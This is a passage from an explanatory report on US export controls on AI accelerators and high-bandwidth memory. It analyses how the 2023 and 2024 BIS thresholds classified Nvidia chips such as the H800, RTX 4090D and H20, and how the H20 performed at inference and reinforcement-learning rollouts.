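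A manufacturer gains very little by combining several dies in one package. Two dies of 800 mm² each would allow a TPP just below 2,560, 7 percent more than a single die allows.

### The A800 and the H800

Under the new test, slower links no longer exempted the A800 and H800. Both chips meet both conditions of 3A090.a. The A800 has the same TPP (4,992) and density (6.04) as the A100. The H800 has a TPP of 15,824 on a die of 814 mm², which makes its density 19.4.

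The A800 was only slightly over the limits for 3A090.a, however. If Nvidia had slowed its arithmetic by 4 percent, its TPP would have been about 4,790 and its density 5.8. The chip would then have fallen under 3A090.b, and BIS could have allowed its export after a notification. To take it out of 3A090 altogether, Nvidia would have had to cut its speed by more than half. The H800 would have needed a cut of about 70 percent to reach 3A090.b and 85 percent to leave 3A090.

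AI customers in China lost only link speed under the 2022 rule, but the 2023 rule denied them most of the arithmetic performance. That loss grows as chips improve because the thresholds are fixed.

### Gaming chips and the RTX 4090D

A density test alone would have covered many consumer products, because gaming graphics cards use advanced processes and their dies are packed with arithmetic units. BIS therefore added a note that excludes a chip from 3A090, whatever its density, if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for datacenters and its TPP is below 4,800. Non-datacenter chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more stay in the entry but qualify for NAC.

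Nvidia's best gaming card was just above the line. Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia 24GB RTX 4090D Dragon for China* puts the RTX 4090 about 10 percent over the limit, which makes its TPP roughly 5,280. In December 2023 Nvidia launched a version for China, the RTX 4090D, based on the same family of chips. It has 456 tensor cores, the units that perform matrix multiplication, instead of 512, according to Overclock3D's *Nvidia launches their RTX 4090D graphics card and confirms it specifications*. The peak clock speed is the same, so TPP falls in proportion to the number of cores:

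5,280 × 456 ÷ 512 ≈ 4,700

That is 2 percent below the threshold. TechNode's *Nvidia launches Chinese version of RTX 4090 to bypass US regulations* (2023) gives the reduction in general-purpose cores as 12.8 percent, but the core counts it lists, 16,384 and 14,592, make it 10.9 percent, the same as for the tensor cores. The new card was about a ninth slower at arithmetic than the original, but it kept 24 gigabytes of memory and sold for about the same price. Nvidia no longer had to notify the US government before selling the card in China.

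| Chip | Market | TPP | Die area | Density | Position under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Datacenter | 4,992 | 826 mm² | 6.0 | 3A090.a, license |
| H800 | Datacenter | 15,824 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | 3A090.a, license |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | About 5,280 | 609 mm² | 8.7 | 3A090.a, eligible for NAC |
| RTX 4090D | Gaming | About 4,700 | 609 mm² | 7.7 | Outside 3A090 |

The 4090D has a higher performance density than the A800. If Nvidia had sold the same silicon as a datacenter card, the card would have met 3A090.a and needed a license that BIS would probably have refused. The outcome depends on what the maker intended the chip for, which can't be determined from the numbers on the data sheet.

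In the November briefing, as published by the trade newsletter WTTL, Kendler told exporters to start by asking whether a product was designed or marketed for datacenters, which she expected manufacturers to know. But she warned that a chip's technical characteristics could make it a datacenter design even if nobody advertised it as one. CSET gives a socket for high-bandwidth connections as an example. So although BIS had just removed its numerical limit on link speed, link speed could still be evidence of a chip's purpose.

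This is a reasonable way to separate gaming cards from the A800, which the 2022 test failed to do. Its weakness is that a buyer can put gaming cards in a datacenter regardless of the maker's intent. They lack NVLink, so they are a poor choice for the largest training runs, but they can do work that fits on one card or a few.

BIS said it added the exclusion to keep the entry from covering more and more consumer chips over time. The fixed figure of 4,800 works against that aim, because the best gaming card of 2022 already exceeded it and cheaper cards will too as chips improve.

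### License Exception NAC

Notified Advanced Computing covers gaming and other non-datacenter chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as datacenter chips in 3A090.b. BIS describes the 3A090.b chips as less powerful chips that a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large AI systems.

To ship such a chip to China, the exporter needs a written purchase order and has to notify BIS through its online licensing system. BIS and the other export control agencies have 25 calendar days to review the sale, after which the system issues either a confirmation number, which the exporter enters in the customs filing, or a notice that the exporter must apply for an ordinary license. Sales to military users don't qualify.

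In practice this is close to a fast license application, and CSET calls it an "expedited license" whose review standard is unknown. A manufacturer can't tell from the published thresholds whether it will be allowed to sell a 3A090.b chip in China. Designing a new chip for this tier is therefore risky, because a company might spend months on it and then find that BIS objects to every sale. A design in the free region doesn't carry this risk as long as the rule stays the same.

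BIS amended the rule in April 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) lists the corrections, and none of them changes a threshold or a formula. In 3A090 itself, the only listed correction removes the reference to the missing Note 4. The changes around the entry had more effect:

- BIS split the exception in two. NAC now covers sales that require a notification, and a new exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, covers those that don't.
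- Notifications became mandatory for sales to companies with headquarters in China, wherever the buyer is located. Before this, a seller could send an RTX 4090 to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Vietnam without telling BIS.
- Exporters have to state the chip's TPP and performance density in the notification and attach a data sheet or similar document that shows what the chip is for and how the maker markets it.
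- Computers that contain 3A090.b chips got their own paragraph, 4A090.b, which BIS had left empty by mistake. For more than four months, that entry had covered the chips' more powerful relatives inside a server but not the 3A090.b chips themselves.

### Why BIS added density

BIS dropped the interconnect condition because of the A800 and H800. According to the notice, it added performance density to prevent a workaround that nobody had yet needed, in which a buyer combines a larger number of smaller datacenter chips to get the same computing power.

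A density limit makes it more expensive to replace one powerful chip with several weaker ones. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 can be exported freely only if it uses more than one square millimeter of advanced silicon for every 3.2 points of TPP. Matching one H800 with such chips would take at least 4,945 mm² of silicon, compared with 814 mm² in the H800. The buyer would also pay for seven packages instead of one, and for the extra boards, electricity and floor space. To match the arithmetic speed of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, a company would need about 13,500 chips with a TPP just below 2,400.

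This raises the cost of computing power but doesn't cap it, because the rule doesn't limit how many of these chips a company can buy. Kendler acknowledged at her briefing that the controls focus on individual chips, while a buyer can reach the capabilities that worry BIS by networking many chips together. She asked industry for technical ideas that would put a hard limit on the size of such a network.

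In the notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suggested that it might exempt sealed sets of up to 256 AI chips from 3A090. The chips in a set could communicate freely with one another but exchange no more than one gigabyte per second with anything outside, in at least one direction. Cryptographic signatures would let each chip check that its neighbors belonged to the same set. The proposed limit is hundreds of times lower than the 600 gigabytes per second of 2022, though it applies to a whole group of chips instead of each one. BIS evidently still saw interconnect as a way to control training, but had abandoned a threshold that a designer could meet with a small change to an existing chip.

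### Does density single out the right chips?

CSET describes density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is. Newer designs and processes fit more arithmetic into each square millimeter, which usually saves energy and lowers the cost of training. Because of density, the rule treats two Nvidia datacenter products with almost the same TPP differently. The V100, from 2017, performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second on an 815 mm² die, so its TPP is 2,000 and its density is 2.5. The L4, from 2023, has a TPP of about 1,940 on a 294 mm² die, so its density is 6.6. The V100 falls outside 3A090, while the L4 falls under 3A090.a and needs a license.

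The rule restricts the L4 and frees the V100, which makes sense on energy efficiency. The V100 draws up to 300 watts and the L4 only 72, so a datacenter full of L4s would get about four times as much arithmetic from the same power supply. In other respects, the older V100 is better for AI. It has three times the L4's memory bandwidth, 900 gigabytes per second against 300, and it has NVLink, which the L4 lacks. It would produce text faster from a language model that fits in its memory, and it would be much easier to build into a training cluster. Treating the two chips this way therefore makes sense only if the cost of arithmetic is the main concern.

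The density limit affects small, efficient chips most. If a manufacturer moves a design to a better process and halves its area without making it faster, its density doubles, and the chip can go from being freely exportable to facing a presumption of denial. This gives designers who want to sell in China a reason to use more silicon than a chip needs.

The rule again leaves out very small chips, because density doesn't count below a TPP of 1,600. At the H800's density, a chip just under that figure would need a die of only 82 mm². Ten of them would match an H800's arithmetic with no more silicon, and the rule would allow them links of any speed. So the workaround that BIS set out to prevent is still possible with smaller chips. It is awkward, though, because ten such chips bonded to one circuit board would count as a single chip with a TPP near 16,000. The manufacturer would have to give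 each chip its own board and memory and connect the boards with cables or sockets. That would cost a good deal more than a single large chip, and the extra communication would also slow the system down.

The same aggregation rule also affects designs with several dies. Suppose a manufacturer has two 800 mm² chips, each with a TPP of 2,390 and a density of 3.0. Separately, neither falls under 3A090. In one package, they have a combined TPP of 4,780. Their density is still 3.0, but the threshold at that TPP is 1.6, so the pair falls under 3A090.b. The rule therefore discourages combining the chips in one package, but the manufacturer can still put them on separate boards in the same server. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained to another commenter that 3A090 and 4A090 are based on the performance of a single chip.

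The process used to make a secondary die can also change whether a chip is controlled. Suppose a chip with a TPP of 2,300 has a 600 mm² die for arithmetic and a 200 mm² die for caches and connections. If both dies use non-planar transistors, the density is 2.9 and the chip is not controlled. If the manufacturer makes the second die on a cheaper planar process, only the first die's 600 mm² counts. The density rises to 3.8 and the chip falls under 3A090.b, although it is no faster and its technology is, if anything, less advanced.

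Any rule with fixed numbers will have oddities like these at the margins. A more serious problem is that density falls whenever a manufacturer disables arithmetic units, because the silicon stays on the die and still counts as area. A chip from the newest process with most of its arithmetic units disabled can have the same density as an old chip running at full speed. But the new chip keeps the other improvements of its generation, including faster memory and links, and the 2023 rule limits neither.

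The easiest option for a manufacturer was therefore to design a large, modern die with a TPP just below 2,400 and fit as much memory bandwidth around it as possible. CSET reports that foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, lack the tools to work out TPP or density from a customer's design files. BIS gave them a cruder warning sign, a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. Memory thus entered the chip rules in 2023 as a sign of a suspicious order, but Nvidia could still attach as much of it as it liked to a chip that met the TPP and density limits, as it did with the H20.

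## Why was the H20 below the limits, and how capable was it?

Nvidia answered the 2023 rule with three datacenter chips for China: the H20, the L20 and the L2. Patel, Nishball and Xie, of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (2023) that Nvidia had samples by November 9, 2023, about three weeks after BIS released the rule and eight days before it took effect. They expected mass production within a month, but TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) placed the H20's mass production in the second quarter of 2024.

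### Classifying the H20, L20 and L2

The H20 uses the same die as the H100, with most of its arithmetic performance removed. The classification takes four steps:

1. The chip performs 148 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. The 8-bit speed of 296 trillion gives the same result.
2. The die measures 814 mm², so its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9.
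3. Paragraph 3A090.a requires a TPP of at least 4,800 or a density of at least 5.92. The H20 has neither.
4. Paragraph 3A090.b requires a TPP of at least 2,400 or a density of at least 3.2. The H20 is 1 percent below the first figure and 9 percent below the second.

Nvidia could therefore sell the H20 in China without a license or a notification. Two trillion more operations per second would have put it in 3A090.b.

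Under the density condition, a chip with a TPP of 2,368 is below the limits only if its die is larger than 740 mm². Nvidia therefore had to use a full-sized H100 die for a product with 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed. But it already had that die, which helps explain how it produced samples so quickly.

The L20 uses the AD102 chip, which is also in the RTX 4090, with 48 gigabytes of ordinary graphics memory, according to Guru3D. It performs 119.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 1,912 and a density of 3.1. Because the L20 is a datacenter card, the limit that mattered was a density of 3.2, which allows a TPP of about 1,950 on this die. Guru3D wrote that Nvidia had adjusted the card to fit the 4,800 threshold, but that is the limit for gaming cards.

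The L2 reportedly uses the same 294 mm² die as the L4, the small datacenter card that the 2023 rule put in 3A090.a. On a die that small, a TPP of 1,600 or more gives a density above 5.4, so the L2 could avoid the limits only by keeping its TPP below 1,600. Its reported speed of 193 trillion operations per second at 8 bits gives a TPP of 1,544, about a fifth less than the L4's.

| Chip | 16-bit dense speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Die area | Density | Nearest limit |
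|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 119.5 | 1,912 | 609 mm² | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | About 97 | 1,544 | 294 mm² | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

Each of the three chips is within 4 percent of a different boundary. Nvidia evidently took three dies it was already making and worked out the most arithmetic the rule would allow on each. The H20 is the only one with HBM and the only one that became important for large language models.

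### The H20 beside the H100 and H200

Since the rule did not limit memory or interconnect speed, Nvidia had no reason to cut either. The H20 has more memory and memory bandwidth than the H100, which Nvidia lists at 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second. It also has the H100's full NVLink speed, which Nvidia had cut by more than half to make the H800.

| Chip | TPP | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | NVLink bandwidth | Operations per byte at 8 bits |
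|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 74 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 591 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 412 |

The last column is the machine balance from the roofline formula. Memory limits the H100 on any job below 591 operations per byte, but it limits the H20 only below 74. Above 74, the H20's lower arithmetic speed starts to slow jobs down, and above 591 the H100 is 6.7 times as fast.

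For its other customers, Nvidia offered the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but faster and larger memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes this upgrade as aimed at decode. The H20 also has faster and larger memory than the H100, but far slower arithmetic. Because it also draws only 400 watts, compared with the H100's 700, it has about twice the H100's memory bandwidth per watt.

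Nvidia later improved the H20's memory again, bringing it level with the H200's. *GQLA* (2026), a paper on attention methods, gives figures for a version called the H20-3e that imply a memory bandwidth of about 4.8 terabytes per second. Servers with 141-gigabyte H20s are also in use in China.

### One user and a 70-billion-parameter model

Suppose an H20 and an H100 each run a language model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each. The weights take up 70 gigabytes and fit on either chip. The calculation assumes one user, a dense model (one that uses every parameter for every token), and hardware that reaches its advertised speeds. It leaves out the KV cache and the arithmetic of attention, both of which are small at short contexts.

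To decode one token, the chip has to read all the weights once:

- H20: 70 GB ÷ 4.0 TB/s = 17.5 milliseconds
- H100: 70 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s = 20.9 milliseconds

The arithmetic for that token, about 140 billion operations, takes 0.5 milliseconds on the H20 and less than 0.1 on the H100, so even the H20's reduced arithmetic units are idle 97 percent of the time.

Prefill reverses the result. A prompt of 2,000 tokens needs 280 trillion operations:

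- H20: 280 trillion ÷ 296 trillion per second = 0.95 seconds
- H100: 280 trillion ÷ 1,979 trillion per second = 0.14 seconds

A user of the H20 waits 0.8 seconds longer for the first token, but each later token arrives 3.4 milliseconds sooner. The two chips take the same total time at about 240 tokens of output.

| Length of answer | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 2.7 s | 2.2 s |
| 1,000 tokens | 18.4 s | 21.0 s |
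| 10,000 tokens | 176 s | 209 s |

The H20 generally finishes first if the model writes at least one token for every eight or so in the prompt. A chatbot that generates long reasoning before answering easily meets that condition, but a program that reads a long document and returns a paragraph doesn't.

Real chips run slower than their advertised peaks. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, measured H20s at 81 percent of their advertised memory bandwidth and 89 percent of their 8-bit arithmetic peak. Whole programs fall further short. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) found that roofline estimates for an H100 missed the measured time by 35 to 47 percent in decode and by 43 to 75 percent in prefill, partly because each decoding step has fixed overhead that bandwidth and arithmetic speed don't account for. The H20's lead in decode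 is smaller than these errors, so the example shows that the two chips are close for a single user, but not which is faster in practice. The H20's deficit in prefill is much larger.

### Large batches, long contexts and mixture-of-experts models

Few operators give a whole chip to one user. When the H20 in the example decodes for several users at once, it reads the weights only once per step, but each extra user adds 0.47 milliseconds of arithmetic. With 37 users, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. With 44 users, a step takes as long on the H20 as on the H100, which is using only a small share of its arithmetic capacity at that point. From about 300 users onward, the H100 is 6.7 times as fast.

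An operator needs enough memory to reach such batches, because each conversation has its own KV cache. In a model with the layout of Meta's Llama 3 70B, the cache for a conversation of 8,192 tokens takes up about 1.3 gigabytes at 8 bits. An H100 has 10 gigabytes left after loading the weights, enough for seven such conversations. An H20 has 26 gigabytes left, enough for nineteen. Both chips need about 24 milliseconds per step, so the H20 produces 2.7 times as many tokens per second. The H20 is therefore better for long conversations on a single chip, mainly because of its larger memory.

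That advantage disappears in a full server. Eight chips can share one copy of the weights, which leaves room for more than 400 of these conversations on eight H100s and more than 500 on eight H20s. By the same calculation, ignoring traffic between chips, the H20 server is now limited by its arithmetic speed while the H100 server is not, and the H100s lead by about 5 percent.

Mixture-of-experts models favor the H20 because they raise the crossover point. The chip has to read every expert that any token in the batch needs. If each token uses k of E experts at random, Liu gives the expected share of experts that a batch of B tokens uses as 1 − (1 − k/E)^B. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 8 of 256 experts per token, 64 tokens use 87 percent of the experts. The chip then reads most of the 671 billion parameters but computes with only 37 billion per token. Counting only the weights, Liu calculates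 that an H20 system would reach its arithmetic limit at about 670 conversations, compared with 37 for a dense model.

DeepSeek's method of attention works against it. The method compresses the KV cache, so the chip reads fewer bytes but does more arithmetic on each. StepFun's *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), a report by a Chinese AI company on its own model, puts this at 512 operations per byte, close to the H800's balance of 591 and far above the H20's 74. Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses a more common kind of attention that needs only 32. StepFun estimated what each model would cost to run at rental prices of $2 an hour for an H800 and $0.80 for an H20, with both chips at peak speed:

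| Model and context length | H800, cost per million decoded tokens | H20, cost per million decoded tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 8,000 tokens | $0.07 | $0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 32,000 tokens | $0.21 | $0.50 |
| Qwen3-235B, 8,000 tokens | $0.14 | $0.08 |
| Qwen3-235B, 32,000 tokens | $0.54 | $0.21 |

Running DeepSeek-V3 costs more than twice as much on the H20 as on the H800, while running Qwen3 costs about half as much, or less. Much of the H20's advantage on Qwen3 comes from its lower rental price. Based on the same figures, one H800 is about 30 percent faster than one H20 at the shorter context, and the two are equally fast at the longer one.

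Long contexts therefore help the H20 only if the model uses a suitable kind of attention. *GQLA* similarly finds that attention suited to an H800 is limited by arithmetic speed on the H20-3e and leaves memory bandwidth idle. Chinese developers can design models for the H20, as StepFun partly did. StepFun's attention method needs 128 operations per byte.

### What engineers measured

The most detailed public tests come from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that runs H20s on a very large scale. In *Together with SGLang*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) served the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3. They used eight H20s to process prompts of 4,096 tokens (prefill) and sixteen to generate answers of 1,536 tokens (decode). After extensive tuning, each eight-chip server processed 16,500 prompt tokens per second or generated 5,700 output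 tokens per second.

The speed of decode depended on how long Ant was willing to let each user wait:

| Limit on time per token | Conversations per chip | Output tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 30 ms | 12 | 423 |
| 50 ms | 32 | 675 |
| 70 ms | 48 | 714 |

Going from 12 conversations to 48 raised output by only 69 percent, which suggests that the chips were running short of something other than memory bandwidth. A second test by Zhang and colleagues showed that it was arithmetic. They used speculative decoding, in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks the guesses together. This takes more arithmetic but fewer memory reads. With one conversation per chip, guessing further ahead raised output from 43 to 52 tokens per second because the H20 had spare arithmetic capacity. With 32 conversations, it lowered output from 675 to 554 because that capacity was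 already in use.

Liu's calculations are consistent with this. He estimates that a similar model on sixteen H20s, with the work divided the same way, would spend 3 milliseconds per step on arithmetic and 15 milliseconds on memory at 64 conversations. Scaling up his estimate makes the two times equal at around 390 conversations, or 24 per chip. Ant's busier services were above that level.

Comparable figures exist for stronger chips, though nobody ran them under the same conditions:

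- LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), from a group that publishes work on software for running language models, reports 52,300 prompt tokens and 22,300 output tokens per second for each server of eight H100s. The test used 96 chips and shorter prompts of 2,000 tokens.
- DeepSeek's own service averaged 1,850 output tokens per second for each H800, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025).

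Compared with these results, an H20 decodes DeepSeek's models at between a quarter and two-fifths of the speed of a stronger chip. This is far below the 2023 estimate by Patel and colleagues that one of the new chips would be over 20 percent faster than an H100 at running language models. Their figure is close to the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths, 1.19, so it's a fair estimate for a lightly loaded chip but not for a busy service running DeepSeek-R1.

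Price matters to buyers as well as speed per chip, and the H20 is much cheaper. At StepFun's rental prices, Ant's best result costs $0.31 per million output tokens and DeepSeek's average costs $0.30. An H20 customer therefore pays about the same for computing, but needs more chips, buildings and network equipment.

In prefill, the H100s in the LMSYS test were about three times as fast as Ant's H20s, which is less than half the ratio of their peak arithmetic speeds. But prefill was still the H20's main weakness in services with long prompts. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) uses measured speeds to model a service with prompts that average 27,000 tokens and answers of 1,024 tokens. In this model, the best arrangement of 96 H20s assigned 72 to prefill and 24 to decode. Replacing a third of the H20s with H200s raised total throughput by 54 percent.

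The H20 did best in a test with a single user. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (August 2026) described a server of eight 141-gigabyte H20s that produced 271 tokens per second from a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, compared with a published result of 384 tokens per second on the B300, a much newer Nvidia chip. The B300 was only 1.42 times as fast, although it has 1.67 times the H20's memory bandwidth and about 46 times its peak arithmetic speed in the number formats used. The true gap may be wider, because the engineers tuned the H20 system heavily for this case and took the B300 figure from elsewhere, but even a gap twice as large would be much smaller than the difference in arithmetic speed.

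### Why reasoning models and reinforcement learning mattered

When Nvidia designed the H20, most chatbots answered without reasoning first. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, almost a year after the rule. In the example with 70 billion parameters, an H20 takes about three minutes to produce a 10,000-token response, most of it intermediate reasoning. Processing the prompt takes less than one second of that, so the H20's worst weakness, its slow arithmetic, hardly affects the total time.

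Faster or cheaper decode can also improve a model's answers. StepFun argues that longer thinking makes a model more capable, so a company with a fixed budget can use its savings on decode to let the model think longer. Speed is also valuable in itself. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) models tokens as worth more to a customer when they arrive faster, since people and programs have to wait for the last one.

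Developers train reasoning models largely with reinforcement learning, which made decode part of training. The model writes many attempts at a problem, called rollouts. A program or another model scores them, and the developer updates the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The update needs arithmetic, as ordinary training does. Writing the rollouts is decode, and both *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) and the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describe it as depending mainly on memory bandwidth.

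In *AReaL-Hex*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps the H20 by training models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on mathematical reasoning with H20s, H800s and a mixture of the two. Per token, the H20 was 2.72 times as cost-efficient as the H800 at generating rollouts, but the H800 was 3.12 times as cost-efficient at updating the model.

Those ratios depend on prices. Yan and colleagues give $5.28 an hour for an H800 and $1.85 for an H20, which they took from *MegaScale-Infer* (2025). *MegaScale-Infer* gives these numbers as prices relative to an L20, not in dollars, but the ratio is the same. Ignoring price, one H20 generated rollouts about 5 percent more slowly than one H800, while the H800 updated the model roughly nine times as fast as the H20. The test used a version of the H800 with memory bandwidth of only 2 terabytes per second, half the H20's. The H20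 would probably have done worse against the usual version.

For the same budget, H20s and H800s together trained the models 1.31 to 1.50 times as fast as H800s alone, and 2.29 to 2.76 times as fast as H20s alone. A Chinese company that had bought H800s before October 2023 could therefore get more out of them by adding H20s for the rollouts and keeping the H800s for the updates. A company with only H20s was much worse off, and the H20 remained a poor chip for pre-training, which has no rollouts.

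In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security named both the "development and deployment" of AI models in China among its concerns, so it had considered running models as well as training them. But the rule's thresholds used TPP and performance density, which indicate a chip's value for training and prefill far better than its value for decode. As decode took up more of the work, the H20 became more useful even though its TPP and performance density stayed the same.

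### Sales

Nvidia reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter that ended on April 27, 2025, all from before that month's license requirement. It reports revenue but not the number of chips sold, and outside estimates of that number are much less certain. Zhang and colleagues called the H20 "widely available" in September 2025, and LMSYS still described it as widely deployed in August 2026, when engineers were using it to run a model released well after the chip.

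## How did the December 2024 rule limit high-bandwidth memory?

On December 2, 2024, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that suppliers ship separately from a processor. The rule didn't affect Nvidia's H20, which the company was still selling freely in China, because the H20's HBM ships with its processor. BIS was targeting Chinese chip designers, who bought foreign HBM to build alternatives to Nvidia's chips.

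### How HBM is built and who makes it

An HBM stack is a pile of DRAM dies connected by vertical wires through the silicon. It sits beside the processor on an interposer, usually a flat piece of silicon with very dense wiring. The short distance makes room for thousands of connections. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, explains that this gives far more bandwidth than ordinary memory, which reaches the processor through a circuit board.

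Each HBM2 or HBM3 stack has 1,024 data lines. HBM2, the older generation, runs each line at about 2 gigabits per second, for a total of about 256 gigabytes per second per stack. HBM3 runs each line at up to 6.4 gigabits per second, for a total of up to 819 gigabytes per second.

A memory company makes the HBM stacks, and a packaging company later joins them to the processor. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* points out that this separate step allows a government to restrict HBM separately from processors. The leading producers are Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. China produced almost no HBM in 2024. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of the Ascend 910C, the Chinese company Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025, found HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix.

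To justify the control, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that China's advanced chips rely on imported high-bandwidth memory and that the control should slow China's attempts to produce such chips itself.

### The threshold in 3A090.c

The rule added a paragraph .c to ECCN 3A090. It covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter:

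memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the package or stack ÷ area of the package or stack

If a package encloses the stack, the exporter uses the package's bandwidth and area. The table applies the formula to one stack of each generation and, for comparison, to a chip of GDDR6, the memory on many graphics cards. The dimensions are typical published values.

| Memory | Bandwidth | Dimensions | Area | Density (GB/s per mm²) |
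|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 chip | 64 GB/s | 12 × 14 mm | 168 mm² | 0.4 |
| HBM2 stack | 256 GB/s | 7.75 × 11.87 mm | 92 mm² | 2.8 |
| HBM3 stack | 819 GB/s | 11 × 11 mm | 121 mm² | 6.8 |

BIS stated that "all HBM stacks currently in production exceed this threshold", and the figures for HBM2 and HBM3 are consistent with this. Ordinary memory is so far below the threshold of 2 that the test is unlikely to cover it by accident.

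BIS limited bandwidth density rather than total bandwidth to prevent a simple workaround. If it had limited each stack to 200 gigabytes per second, a supplier could have made smaller, slower stacks and sold more of them for each processor, at little extra cost. A stack with half the area and half the bandwidth has the same density, so shrinking stacks this way doesn't avoid the limit in 3A090.c. The definition also covers memory that doesn't follow the industry's HBM standard, as long as its density is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter.

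The threshold is much harder to meet through redesign than the ones BIS had set for processors. The A100 was only 4 percent above the limit on arithmetic, but bandwidth would have to fall by 28 percent in an HBM2 stack and 70 percent in an HBM3 stack to reach 2 GB/s per mm². A supplier could instead enlarge the package, because the rule divides bandwidth by package area. But an HBM3 package would have to be about 410 mm², half the size of an H100's die, and few designers could fit several of those beside a processor.

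Anyone shipping HBM above the threshold to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo needs a license. This includes HBM made abroad with American technology, which matters because two of the three leading producers are Korean. BIS presumes it will deny licenses for sales to Chinese companies and approve them for companies with headquarters and parents outside the embargoed countries, such as an American firm with a plant in China. A seller also needs a license to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country. License Exception NAC doesn't apply to HBM.

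### License Exception HBM and the figure of 3.3

The same rule created License Exception HBM, which allows some shipments without a license if the density is below 3.3. Several accounts have confused this figure with the control threshold. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China*, for example, gives 3.3 as the limit for any HBM exported to China. But the control starts above 2:

| Memory bandwidth density | Treatment for shipments to China |
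|---|---|
| 2 or less | Outside 3A090.c |
| Above 2 and below 3.3 | License required, unless the shipment meets every condition of the exception |
| 3.3 or more | License required, with no exception |

The HBM2 stack in the earlier table has a density of 2.8, which puts it in the middle band. HBM3 is far above that band and doesn't qualify for the exception. HBM2E, the generation between them, doesn't qualify either. It typically supplies at least 410 gigabytes per second from a stack no larger than an HBM3 stack, so its density is at least 3.4.

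The conditions, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, are designed to keep track of every stack:

- The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or a listed allied country, and no parent company in China or another embargoed country.
- The company that designed the finished chip must buy the HBM directly. Sales to distributors don't qualify.
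- The HBM must go straight to the site that will package it with the processor, and that site can't be part of a facility in China that makes advanced chips.
- The finished chip must stay below the thresholds in 3A090. There is a narrow exemption for some work covered by a temporary general license.

A packaging site owned by an American or allied company must confirm in writing that it packaged the HBM and sent it to the designer. Any other site, including a Chinese-owned one, must return the finished chips to the seller, who counts the stacks inside before sending the chips on. If the count differs by more than 1 percent, such as more than 100 stacks missing from an order of 10,000, the seller must stop shipments to that designer and that site until someone explains the difference.

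A Chinese designer could use the exception if it met these conditions and no other restriction applied to it. It could put HBM2 in a modest processor, such as one for network equipment, but not in a rival to the H100, because that chip would exceed the limits in 3A090.

### HBM inside a finished chip

A technical note in 3A090.c excludes packages that contain both HBM and a logic chip if their "dominant function" is processing. 3A090.c therefore doesn't cover an accelerator such as the H100 or H20, however much HBM it contains. The exclusion doesn't apply to a stack attached to a small logic die that only controls the memory. Every modern HBM stack has such a base die, so without this limit a supplier could have claimed that its stacks contained logic and were therefore excluded.

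The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that it was concerned about high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a stand-alone product. Once a manufacturer builds HBM into a chip, BIS wrote, the controls on that chip are "sufficient". This is true of the H100, which needs an export license, but not of the H20, which didn't need one at the time, so the HBM inside it could be exported without a license.

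Under the rule, a Chinese chip designer needed a license to import HBM3, which BIS would probably refuse, but a Chinese cloud company could import the same memory without a license if it was already packaged in Nvidia's H20s. Each H20 had 4.0 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. If the designer made a chip with the same TPP and die area as the H20, License Exception HBM would allow it only HBM2. Six stacks of HBM2 supply about 1.5 terabytes per second, less than 40 percent of the bandwidth of the chip Nvidia could sell to the same customers.

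This difference makes sense if the goal was to hold back Chinese chip production, as BIS said. It doesn't make sense as a way to limit the memory bandwidth available to Chinese AI companies, and it gave them another reason to buy from Nvidia instead of Huawei for the few months until April 2025.

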